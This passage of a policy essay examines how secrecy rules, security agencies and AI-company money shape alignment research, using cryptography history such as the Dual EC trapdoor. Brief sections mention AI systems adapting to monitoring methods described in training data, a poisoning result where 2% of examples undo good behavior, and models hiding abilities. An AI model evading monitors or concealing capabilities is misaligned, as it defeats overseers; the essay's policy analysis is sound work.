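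Open publication also exposed bad codes. Hellman and Ralph Merkle published another public-key system in 1978, and Shamir broke its basic version four years later. In a secret field, the people who check a code may be colleagues of those who built it. Alignment researchers also need outsiders to attack their work, because a safety method that looks sound to its inventors can fail in ways they never tested.

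Strong public codes must have made some foreign messages harder for the NSA to read. Outsiders cannot measure that loss, and the agency has never published an account of it. But the harm it predicted in 1980 is difficult to find in the public record, while the benefits of these codes are widespread on the internet.

### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The government also restricted research unrelated to codes. In August 1982, according to Pierce, officials threatened export penalties to get more than 100 unclassified papers withdrawn from an optical engineering conference in San Diego. That autumn, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported on whether such controls were worthwhile. It found that the Soviet Union had acquired a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific publication.

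The panel wanted most university research to be either classified or unrestricted. It allowed a small gray area, but only where a technology was moving quickly from science to practical use, had identifiable military applications, would soon give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit, and was not available from less careful countries. In those cases, the sponsor would have 60 days to ask for changes, but the university would keep the right to publish. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) notes that the panel also recommended limiting the use of contract clauses to control scientific information.

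President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, agencies control federally funded "fundamental research" through classification. The term covers basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Agencies must decide whether classification is appropriate before they award a grant, and review grants periodically afterwards. If they have not classified the work, they may not restrict how researchers conduct or report it, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

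A Physics Today editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called the directive a milestone, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The exception for statutes is large, because it covers the export laws behind the San Diego dispute. But the policy has lasted. A memo reproduced in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* shows that the Defense Department later applied it to research done under contract.

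Under this definition, research counts as fundamental because researchers are free to publish it, so a university that gives a sponsor a veto over publication can lose the protection. US export rules make a similar distinction, and a professor whose work does not qualify as fundamental may need a license before a foreign student can work on certain subjects. Letting a sponsor briefly delay publication to comment is much less risky than giving it a right of approval.

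### Keeping secret work away from teaching

Some research must be secret, and universities have found ways to help with it without imposing secrecy on their own laboratories. At MIT, the Instrumentation Laboratory, led by Charles Stark Draper, designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for nuclear missiles. Students and faculty protested against the missile work in 1969. In 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the laboratory, which became the independent Draper Laboratory in 1973.

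MIT divested Draper Laboratory but kept Lincoln Laboratory, which does classified work on air defense and other military technology at an Air Force base outside Boston. Faculty can collaborate at Lincoln, but secret projects stay off campus, a separation that a faculty committee endorsed again in 2002. Divesting Draper satisfied some critics but did little to reduce military research, since the new laboratory went on designing missile guidance. Lincoln is the more useful model for an AI institute because it lets a professor spend a day a week on sensitive tests in a secure building and still supervise students whose theses are public.

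JASON separates the work by person instead of by place. Founded in 1960, it is a group of a few dozen academic scientists who hold security clearances and spend part of each summer answering questions from defense and other agencies. Most keep ordinary university jobs. Members choose new members. In 2002, DARPA wanted to add people of its own choosing. When JASON refused, DARPA ended its support, and another Pentagon office took over the funding.

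Clearances let JASON's members assess secret evidence that the cryptography group could not see, but they also restrict what members can tell their colleagues. In 1982 the physicist William Happer proposed at a JASON meeting that the military use a laser to create an artificial star high in the atmosphere. Measuring how the air distorted the star's light would let a telescope correct its blurred view. The work stayed classified until 1991. Two French astronomers independently published the basic idea in 1985, but astronomers went years without the military's experimental results.

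### The best cases for restraint

Physicists had better grounds for secrecy in 1940. After the discovery of nuclear fission in late 1938, Leo Szilard asked colleagues to withhold results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway in 1939, and the effort collapsed, but it resumed after the war began. American journals sent sensitive papers to a committee organized by Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, and authors agreed to delay publication. Some papers appeared only in 1946, with their original submission dates, so the authors still got credit for being first.

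One of the withheld results was that pure graphite absorbs few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. In 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that it would not work. Germany relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce. Publishing the American measurement could have corrected Bothe's error, though historians disagree about how much the error mattered, since cost also influenced Germany's choice. Withholding results also drew attention to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that fission had vanished from Western journals and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

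Restraint was possible because few groups could do the work and nearly all the important ones outside Germany eventually cooperated. Many more groups can do alignment research, so if one institute holds back a general method, a company or a university in another country may publish it within months.

The bird flu papers of 2011–12 are closer to an institute's situation, because public money had paid for the research. Groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had made versions of the H5N1 virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. The US government's biosecurity advisers recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish the conclusions without the full methods. But officials had no workable way to send the missing details to the scientists and health agencies that needed them, and Fouchier had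 already described his findings at a conference.

The advisers looked at revised papers in March 2012. They unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's and voted 12 to 6 in favor of publishing Fouchier's. Both appeared by the end of June with their methods included. The review had delayed them by several months and led to clearer explanations of the risks, safety precautions and public health benefits. It had a more lasting effect on the timing of later reviews. Under a new US policy, agencies had to look for such hazards in proposals and ongoing projects instead of waiting for a finished manuscript.

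### What today's agreements allow

The British science ministry (DSIT)'s standard agreement for the Alignment Project is fairly good on publication. Researchers own their results and can use grant money to publish and publicize them. No clause requires the ministry to approve papers. The government gets a permanent, free license to use the results to support other projects, including by publishing them and selling products based on them.

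The difficulties come from other clauses, which define "confidential information" to include anything either side develops during the project and bar the researcher from disclosing the ministry's part. She should be able to publish her own results, because she owns them. But if a government scientist helps design an experiment, the two sides could disagree about who owns the resulting information.

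The ministry can also treat it as a default if any employee of the university "brings the Authority into disrepute", and could then stop paying and demand back everything it has paid so far. For a £450,000 grant spread evenly over 18 months, that would be £300,000 after the first 12 payments. The university would have a chance to fix any problem the ministry considers fixable, but it is hard to see how it could fix a published paper showing that the institute's tests don't work. I doubt officials intend to use the clause this way, but a cautious university lawyer may still worry about it.

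Either side can end the agreement on 30 working days' notice without giving a reason. The agreement's dispute procedure does not cover disputes about withholding money or ending the grant, so a researcher with a complaint about either would have to go to court. In the published example, an official asks in a margin note whether the list of defaults needs changing, so signed versions may differ.

The AI Security Institute told applicants in August 2025 that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the project. It advised applicants who expected to publish, as nearly all academics do, to check with their research sponsor. It also said the agreement was typically not negotiable and gave winners two weeks to sign. Other members of the funding coalition may use different agreements. A researcher could therefore spend a month on the full proposal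 before learning about a restriction.

The institute's first grant scheme had a better rule. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) let recipients own their results if they make every reasonable effort to share them publicly and release any software under an open-source license. A duty to publish helps researchers whose university or industrial partner would prefer to keep the work private.

| Arrangement | Terms that favor openness | Main uncertainty |
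|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project grants from the UK government | Researchers own results; grants cover publishing costs | Case-by-case restrictions; broad rights to end or reclaim a grant |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Researchers must share results and open-source their software | Written agreement can alter these duties |
| NIST AI Consortium | No general veto over research papers in NIST's public guidance | Tight limits on statements about the consortium; rules for national-security work |
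| AI Forge | Projects should use a permissive open-source license | Whether a sponsor can delay or stop a paper |

In the American consortium, besides the set paragraph described earlier, NIST lets members reshare news about the consortium on social media only if NIST posted it first. Research on national security will be more restricted. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* explains that NIST will choose who joins separate groups for this work and will settle some of the security requirements after the consortium launches. A university should find out the requirements before it assigns a doctoral student to such a project.

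AI Forge prefers open-source licenses, but that preference does not determine who can delay a release. Standard US defense contracts forbid contractors to release even unclassified information without approval, unless the information is already public or the contracting officer has determined in writing that the project is fundamental research. Universities should ask for that determination before they sign a subcontract.

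### Which alignment results are dangerous?

Most alignment papers would be of very little use to a criminal or a hostile government. The exceptions need different treatment, depending mainly on whether anyone can fix the weakness a paper describes.

| Result | Main hazard | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, such as a proof about debate or contracts | Very small | Publish at once |
| Evidence that a general safety method fails | Usually embarrassment for those who rely on it | Publish at once |
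| A test for bad behavior | Developers may train on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and make the test useless | Publish the method and examples; keep some questions private |
| A weakness in one company's product | Misuse before the company fixes it | Tell the company first; publish after a repair or a fixed deadline |
| A weakness that nobody can repair, as in a model whose weights are public | Misuse for as long as people use the model | Publish the finding; share working details only with vetted researchers |
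| Details of monitoring now in use | Attackers may adapt to it, as may AI systems trained on the paper | Publish the general design; withhold the exact settings |
| Knowledge that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon | Mass casualties | Agree on controls before funding the work |

Google's Project Zero, a computer security team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Waiting protects users while the company works on a fix, and the deadline stops the company from suppressing the report. AI companies may need more time when a fix requires retraining a model, but an open-ended delay would remove their reason to hurry.

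Papers about how people monitor AI systems for misbehavior may end up in the text that developers use to train those systems, a problem that research on codes did not have. Keeping oversight methods secret is a weak solution, since a method that works only while the system has no information about it is probably not very good. Withholding a few exact settings does little harm to science, but withholding whole methods would prevent other researchers from finding flaws in them.

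Some papers belong in two rows. Baines and colleagues found that 2% of training examples could undo a model's good behavior. This is a warning to developers, but in principle it could also help someone corrupt a model. Publishing it was still right, because developers control their training data and can act on the warning, while few outsiders could use the finding.

### A clause an institute could adopt

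Cryptography was an unusually easy field to review. Wallerstein pointed out that it had only a few dozen researchers and that the NSA understood their work. Alignment is far larger, but an institute needs to review only the papers it pays for, and only a few of those. A grant agreement could include these terms:

1. The award letter lists any sensitive topics in the project. The researcher sends the institute papers on those topics, and any other result that she believes could cause serious harm, before sharing them outside her team. She can publish everything else without asking.
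2. The institute replies within 30 days. If it doesn't, she can publish.
3. The institute may ask for a delay or a cut only if the paper would give someone substantial new help in causing serious harm, or would reveal information that another party supplied in confidence. Embarrassment, lost sales and disagreement with government policy are not grounds.
4. A named scientist at the institute makes the decision after consulting an outside specialist. The written reasons identify the passage and the harm.
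5. The researcher can appeal to three people, one from the institute and two academics chosen by a national academy. At least one of the academics has a security clearance. They decide within 30 days of the institute's reply, and if they don't, she can publish.
6. A restriction that survives the appeal covers only the identified details and ends after six months. Any longer restriction requires a legal power outside the grant, such as classification.
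7. The institute cannot reduce, end or reclaim a grant because of a paper that followed these rules.

The appeal panel resembles the cryptography group's committee, where the NSA also chose a minority of the members, but the appeal panel's decision would bind both sides. The Corson panel asked less of researchers because it left the final decision to the university. US universities should therefore check whether even a six-month limit would affect their status under NSDD-189 and the export rules. An institute could make the appeal panel's decision advisory for these universities.

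The timetable allows at most 60 days before a final answer, the same as in Adleman's grant. This is tolerable in an 18-month project, but it could take up a third to a half of the time in the short projects that UK AISI funds directly. Halving both limits for short projects would be fair. The institute should also record the date it received each paper, so that a researcher who waits does not lose credit to one who doesn't, as the physicists ensured in 1940.

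Every funder in a coalition would need to accept the same clause. Otherwise, a researcher's freedom to publish would depend on which funder paid her. The review workload should be small. If 60 projects each produced three papers, and reviewers had concerns as often as the NSA did with the first 46 papers it reviewed, about eight of the 180 papers would need a closer look. The institute could publish the number of papers it reviewed, delayed and cut each year, to show whether a power meant for rare cases was becoming routine.

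## When a security agency shapes the research

Dual EC was a method of generating random numbers that NIST approved in 2006. Academics had already criticized it in print, and nobody tried to silence them, so a good publication clause would not have kept it out of use. The National Security Agency (NSA) had influence over the standard because it supplied the design, knew far more about the mathematics than NIST did, and reportedly paid a company to use Dual EC.

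### A random number generator with a hidden key

Encryption depends on keys that nobody can guess, so computers need random numbers to create them. A computer collects a small amount of real randomness and uses a formula called a pseudorandom number generator to turn it into a longer sequence of numbers. Anyone who can predict the generator's output can work out the keys, however strong the encryption is.

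Dual EC keeps a secret number *s* and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, which is a curve whose points can be added together. Multiplying a point by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator computes its output from *sQ* and its next secret number from *sP*.

Whoever chose the points may know a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. That person can take an output, recover *sQ* and multiply it by *d*. Since *d* × *sQ* = *s* × *dQ* = *sP*, this reveals the next secret number and all later output. For example, with ordinary numbers, if *Q* is 5 and *d* is 3, then *P* is 15. If *s* is 7, then *sQ* is 35, and multiplying by 3 gives 105, which is also 7 × 15. Anyone could find *s* here by dividing 35 by 5, but there is no practical way to do the equivalent with points on an elliptic curve. Cryptographers call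 a secret like *d* a trapdoor.

Dual EC drops 16 of the 256 bits before each output, so the holder of *d* has to guess them, which takes at most 65,536 tries. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015), in *Dual EC*, describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the points in commercial software with ones whose *d* they knew. With 16 processors, they broke a connection made by one product in less than three seconds and one made by another in about an hour.

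### How it became a standard

The NSA contributed Dual EC to an industry committee, and NIST based its standard on the committee's draft. In October 2004 John Kelsey of NIST asked a committee member, Don Johnson, where *Q* came from. Johnson replied that it was essentially the public key for a random private key. Anyone with that private key could calculate *d*. The committee could have generated *Q* openly instead, but Johnson wrote that the NSA had rejected this and that he was not allowed to discuss it publicly.

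The committee learned of the possible trapdoor in 2005. According to Kelsey, the NSA replied that it had generated the points "in a secure, classified way" and wanted existing devices to qualify for federal certification. NIST added instructions for choosing other points but advised against doing so, and under its rules, products that used other points could not be certified.

In March 2006 Kristian Gjøsteen, a Norwegian mathematician, showed that Dual EC's output was not properly random. Two researchers in the Netherlands soon strengthened his attack. NIST published the standard that June with the flaw still in it. In August 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, publicly explained the trapdoor. NIST kept Dual EC because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret number.

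RSA Security had made the generator the default in a widely used software library, although most academics at the time assumed that nobody would use one so slow and suspicious. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million to make it the default. That September, newspapers used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the agency had a programme for weakening commercial encryption. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual EC, and it later removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard (NIST, 2014).

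Nobody outside the NSA has shown that it kept *d*. Richard George, a former technical director there, said in 2014 that the agency wanted Dual EC for its own use and expected nobody else to choose it because it was so slow. His account is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA Security.

### What NIST's reviewers found

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology asked seven outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, to find out what had gone wrong. The committee's report, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), includes their individual assessments. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had created a trapdoor, but also that NIST had believed in good faith that there was none.

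Felten blamed NIST for deferring to the NSA. At the time NIST had no expert on elliptic curves, and its overworked staff concentrated on the parts of the standard they understood. When researchers found the bias in Dual EC's output, the NSA said the bias didn't need fixing, and NIST accepted this. The obvious fix was to discard more of each output, which would also have made the trapdoor unusable. If Dual EC had dropped 128 bits instead of 16, the holder of *d* would have had 2¹²⁸ possibilities to try, far too many for any computer.

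A NIST employee told the reviewers that the agency had asked itself, "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" The employee thought NIST should instead have asked whether to standardize anything that could contain a trapdoor. An outsider can answer the second question much more easily, because it doesn't require knowing what the NSA intended.

US law requires NIST to consult the NSA, whose advice has sometimes been excellent. In the 1970s the NSA changed part of DES, the government's first public encryption standard. Academics suspected sabotage until they discovered, years later, that the change protected DES from a kind of attack they had not known about. But the NSA also argued for cutting the key from 64 bits to 56, which made trying every key 256 times easier. Felten knew of no technical justification for the cut, and NIST had no written record of how the decision was made. Because the NSA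 had both strengthened and weakened the same standard, NIST needed its own experts to distinguish the good advice from the bad.

NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended hiring more cryptographers, using open competitions where appropriate, and making sure NIST could reject the NSA's advice. Vint Cerf, one of the seven reviewers, thought NIST's staff had probably been too hard on themselves, but he also wrote that NIST must not be subject to an NSA veto.

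### The AES contest

NIST had already shown that it could work more openly. In 1997 it invited cryptographers worldwide to design a replacement for DES, to be called the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Each entry had to encrypt data in 128-bit blocks and support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Entrants had to publish their designs, explain their choices and give up royalties if they won.

NIST accepted 15 entries in 1998, from companies and academics in about a dozen countries. The entrants then tried to break each other's submissions. Cryptographers broke Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, at the conference where the company presented it, and found weaknesses in several others. In 1999 NIST chose five finalists, including entries from IBM and RSA's research laboratory.

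In October 2000, NIST announced the winner, Rijndael, designed by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It had come first in an informal poll at the last of three public conferences. NIST published a long report on its reasons and made AES an official standard in November 2001. The NSA had examined the finalists and advised NIST, but the designs were public, so anyone could look for flaws. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for protecting classified information.

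The contest took nearly five years, which is a long time in AI. Its format also suited encryption unusually well, because a successful attack is hard to dispute and rivals were eager to find one. An alignment method might withstand every attack when tested on today's models but fail on a more capable one. Still, an institute could run a similar contest for narrower tools, such as methods of detecting hidden flaws in a model, and let the entrants attack one another's work.

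### Harmless numbers that nobody explained

The NSA also chose numbers called seeds for a set of elliptic curves that NIST recommended in 2000 for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. A one-way mathematical function turned each seed into a curve, so the NSA could not directly pick the curve it wanted. But it could have tried different seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about. In *How to manipulate curve standards*, Bernstein, Chou and colleagues (2014) calculated the resources such sabotage would require.

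People already distrusted the NSA's signature standards. In *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall that supporters of the RSA system, who had a rival product to defend, accused the agency of putting a trapdoor in an earlier standard. The later doubts about the elliptic curve seeds, however, were not easy for NIST to settle. When the security engineer Steve Weis requested its records on the seeds in 2019, NIST replied that it had none, according to his correspondence in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. The usual story was that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds from a joke such as "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and forgotten the exact words.

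In October, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) showed that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer, reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

This makes sabotage much less plausible. There were about 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998. Even if the NSA could have started the generator at any of them and used any of the first 16 suitable curves, it would have had about a billion (2³⁰) choices. The best-known theory of sabotage relied on 2⁷⁰, about a trillion times as many. A billion choices would still have been enough to find a weakness shared by one curve in a million, but outside mathematicians would have had a fair chance of noticing such a common weakness.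 But the method also produces about as many valid seeds that the NSA never published, and Valsorda could not explain why.

The curves may be insecure even if their origin was innocent. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a New York Times report that one of these weaknesses affects elliptic curves.

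Still, the secrecy about the seeds led to decades of speculation, which Valsorda thinks damaged confidence in sound systems. A one-page note could have explained the choice of seeds. The people involved couldn't make up for the lack of a written record, because they remembered the method wrongly.

### Did military money change American physics?

Dual EC and the seeds were individual decisions, but a security agency that pays for much of a field's research may change the whole field without doing anything underhand. Historians have debated whether this happened to American physics after 1945, when most federal money for the subject came from the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission.

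Paul Forman argued in "Behind Quantum Electronics" (1987) that military money drew physicists toward techniques and devices the military could use, and away from a deeper understanding of nature, even though they believed they were using the money for their own purposes. Daniel Kevles replied in "Cold War and Hot Physics" (1990) that physicists kept their own aims and continued to do fundamental work. He also objected that Forman's argument assumed physics had a true course from which it had strayed.

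The maser, the forerunner of the laser, fits both accounts. The armed services wanted sources of very short radio waves for radar and communications. Charles Townes of Columbia University wanted them for studying molecules. He had the main idea in 1951, while in Washington for a meeting of a Navy committee on such waves. By 1954 his group had built a working maser with military support.

Forman and Kevles could both be right, because funding can shift a field toward applied work without any researcher changing topic. Suppose 50 physicists do fundamental work and 50 do applied work. A funder supports 10 of the fundamental physicists and 40 of the applied ones, and each funded physicist trains two students who stay in the same area. The field now has 70 fundamental and 130 applied physicists, so the applied share has risen from 50% to 65%.

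To settle the dispute, historians would need to know what physicists would have studied with other money. They could look at changes in funding that had nothing to do with the physics. In 1969, for example, Congress barred the Defense Department from funding research without a direct relationship to a military function. Historians could compare groups that lost military money with similar groups that had civilian grants all along. It would support Forman if the groups that lost military money moved to new questions after changing funders, and Kevles if they carried on as before. Historians would also need to track students and rejected proposals, since interviews with successful physicists cannot show which lines of research never got started.

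### Project Camelot

Military sponsorship can also hurt researchers who never took the money. In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, an unclassified study of what causes revolutions in developing countries and how governments could prevent them. A research office at American University in Washington ran the project, which had a planned budget of several million dollars.

In 1965 Hugo Nutini, an anthropologist at the University of Pittsburgh, approached academics in Chile about the project and concealed the Army's role. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist working in Chile, had already declined an invitation to take part, and he told Chilean colleagues that the Army was paying for it. Chilean newspapers and politicians denounced the project as American interference. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara cancelled it that July, before the main research had begun.

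Latin American universities became suspicious of American social scientists, including many with no connection to the Army. President Lyndon Johnson ordered the State Department to review government-sponsored research that might affect foreign relations. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, who studied the affair, reported that some participants had felt freer under Army sponsorship than at a university. They may have been freer, but this did not reassure the Chileans.

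The Alignment Project pays researchers in eight countries. UK AISI names itself as the funder, which avoids Nutini's worst mistake. If a defense or intelligence body contributes money or helps choose the topics, applicants should know that too, because colleagues in their own countries may care about its involvement more than they do.

### What the turn to security has changed

The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names within four months of each other in 2025. Their documents show which subjects gained or lost emphasis around that time, though the changes did not all have the same cause.

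| Subject | UK AISI | US center and NIST consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks and weapons | More prominent | Named as priorities; chemical and biological group restarted |
| Crime using AI | New team shared with the interior ministry | Not a stated priority |
| Bias and fairness | Ruled out as a focus | Fairness dropped from the consortium agreement; some work on bias remains |
| Wider effects on society | First grant scheme closed after 20 awards | Work on labeling synthetic content dropped |
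| Alignment | Large new fund | No dedicated group |

Peter Kyle defended the British change by arguing that the government had to protect citizens from people who would use AI against them and their institutions, and that better security would give the public the confidence to adopt AI. This is a reasonable argument. Governments know things about criminals and hostile states that universities don't, and a minister can defend spending on security more easily than on a vaguer idea of safety.

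The American consortium, by contrast, has turned toward commerce at least as much as toward security. Howard Lutnick said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. NIST linked the consortium's new direction to its strategy for American technology leadership, a 2025 executive order and the government's AI action plan. NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, said the aim was to encourage innovation.

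In Britain, the grants changed quickly. The Systemic Safety Grants had funded research on how AI interacts with the wider society and economy. Less than three weeks after the renaming, UK AISI opened its Challenge Fund, which focused on "four critical AI security challenges" and gave cyberattacks and misuse as examples. Applicants could still propose other topics, and the earlier scheme might have ended anyway. But alignment research gained the most. At the usual maximum of £200,000 each, the 20 systemic grants would have cost £4 million, while the Alignment Project's first round came to about £27 million.

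So far, Britain's turn to security seems to have reduced research on AI's social effects but not on alignment. Alignment fits easily under the new name, since an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a security problem. Alignment questions with no obvious use to a security agency, such as whose intentions an AI system should follow when its users disagree, may fit less easily.

A research topic can also remain while its focus changes. The group that NIST runs with IARPA has "Bias Effects" in its name, but its work for intelligence analysts is unlikely to show whether a model treats loan applicants unfairly.

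The closest parallel with Dual EC would be an intelligence agency advising an institute on which safeguards or tests to recommend. The agency would want its own country's models to be secure, but it might also want a way into models that foreigners use. No public evidence suggests that this has happened at either institute.

### How an institute can take an agency's advice

An institute needs at least one person on staff who understands each method it endorses well enough to find a flaw like the one in Dual EC. If that isn't possible, it should pay an outside specialist who does not also work for the agency advising it. NIST had hired an elliptic curve expert by the time of the 2014 review, but it had published the Dual EC standard eight years earlier.

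Staff should also record the reasons for a choice when they make it, including who proposed it and which objections they rejected. This applies to research topics as well as technical standards. After Dual EC, NIST began requiring its standards to acknowledge all NSA contributions. If part of a reason is secret, the institute can still name the agency that gave it. The institute can also avoid arbitrary choices that outsiders must take on trust. To choose 200 test questions from a pool of 10,000, for example, it could publish a fingerprint of the numbered pool, then use the next national lottery draw to select the questions. Outsiders would then have less reason to suspect an agency of picking questions that hide a weakness, and the questions could stay private.

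Finally, outsiders should be able to attack a method before the institute recommends it, and the institute should have to answer them in public. NIST received Gjøsteen's paper three months before it approved Dual EC. A rule requiring a written reply to every serious technical objection would have forced NIST either to fix the bias, which would have closed the trapdoor, or to admit that it was relying on the NSA's word.

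## When AI companies pay for safety research

UK AISI tests models made by companies that also give it early access to those models, help pay for its grants, supply computing to its grantees and hire its staff. If the institute publishes an unwelcome result, a company could stop doing any of these things. Officials can see what they might lose even if no company threatens them. This might lead to gentler tests, topics that nobody proposes, or papers that come out after a product launch instead of before it. Outsiders would find any of these effects hard to notice.

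### Money, credits and joint research

OpenAI gave the Alignment Project $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the £27 million total. At the average grant size, this pays for about 12 of the 60 projects. AISI said the new funding announced at that time came to £12 million, but the UK government did not say how much of the other £6.4 million came from Microsoft, and it gave no figure for Anthropic.

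OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money does not influence the selection process and only lets the fund support more projects. This is believable for the first round, because OpenAI described the proposals it was helping to fund as already vetted. But each funder was also allowed to score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services were both funders when the round opened. The AI Security Institute's guidance does not show whether either company did so.

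Applicants also had to give the funders any information needed for background checks, and the funders could remove applications that failed the checks. A researcher who wanted to show that Anthropic's models hide their abilities might therefore have had to send her plan to Anthropic first.

Companies also have links to the project's advisory board. One adviser, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024, but the government's list of advisers gives only his post at Carnegie Mellon University. Neither link is improper, and both advisers know the field well, but applicants should not have to find out about these links themselves.

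Google DeepMind has a separate research agreement with the institute. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* promises shared data and ideas, joint publications, and joint research on topics such as monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. Fortune (2025) asked whether the institute could stay objective about a partner's models. William Isaac, Google DeepMind's director of responsibility, did not answer directly. He said the agreement was separate from the company's other dealings with the institute, concerned future questions rather than present models, and involved no payment, and that the researchers would publish their results.

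Publication and the absence of payment are safeguards, but they don't rule out a conflict of interest. If the two teams develop a monitoring method together and Google DeepMind builds it into a product, the institute may later have to judge whether its own method works. It would be sensible to give that job to staff who had no part in the research.

Companies' contributions are much larger at the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists £100 million of public money, £100 million in computing and model credits from OpenAI, and up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support from Anthropic. The two companies could therefore supply two-thirds of the lab's resources. The lab will be an independent nonprofit, with advisers from universities, industry and charities.

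Stan (2026), in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*, stressed that the companies are giving model credits rather than cash. A lab cannot pay a biologist with credits, or use one company's credits to study a rival's models. Credits may also cost the donor less than their stated value. If running the models costs a company 40% of the list price, £100 million in credits costs it £40 million.

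The lab's first tasks are to detect biological threats early and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, so it will not mainly be judging its donors. But its remit includes biological risks that advances in AI make worse, and it may one day have to report that a donor's model has contributed to such a risk.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, has promised computing worth $250 million over five years. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that the computing will support British academic laboratories that study the safety of AI agents. The pledge averages $50 million (about £37 million) a year, more than the Alignment Project's whole first round. Even if Nvidia never comments on a proposal, a gift this large will draw academics toward experiments that need many chips and away from theory.

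### What critics say, and the government's case

The strongest evidence that UK AISI depends on others came in September 2026. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that the institute regained access after 17 days but has no legal power to demand it.

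The episode shows that the institute can lose its most important resource overnight. It does not show a company punishing the institute for its findings, because the request came from a government. The institute depends far less on OpenAI's £5.6 million. The October budget alone added £120 million of public money for the institute, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

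People also move between government and AI companies. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Rishi Sunak, who created the institute as prime minister, later became an adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* mentions Anthropic's part in a research partnership launched in July 2025, the month the Alignment Project began. UK government records show that a civil servant whose title was head of AI engineering left on 1 December 2025 and joined Anthropic's technical staff the next day.

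The most public dispute concerned Matt Clifford, the chair of ARIA, which is one of the Alignment Project's funders. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that Clifford became Anthropic's head of international affairs in 2026 and planned to keep both posts. ARIA was already a customer of Anthropic. A government department had reviewed the arrangement and accepted it on the condition that Clifford stay out of any ARIA business that might pose a conflict. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the arrangement a clear conflict of interest, though nobody accused Clifford of doing anything improper. He announced his resignation from ARIA five days after starting the new job.

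Hiring can also affect an institute's ideas. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind to join UK AISI and became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls believing when he arrived that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He thinks companies' safety work covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. If he is right, an institute that recruits from AI companies may adopt their view of which questions matter, even if every recruit is honest.

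Ministers argue that the work needs the companies' help and will benefit the public. The UK government presented the new Alignment Project money as a way to build public trust in AI and so encourage people to use it. OpenAI argues that independent teams can explore ideas that do not fit any company's plans, and that some of these ideas may matter most if today's methods stop working. In November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the institute, though they could refuse (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)).

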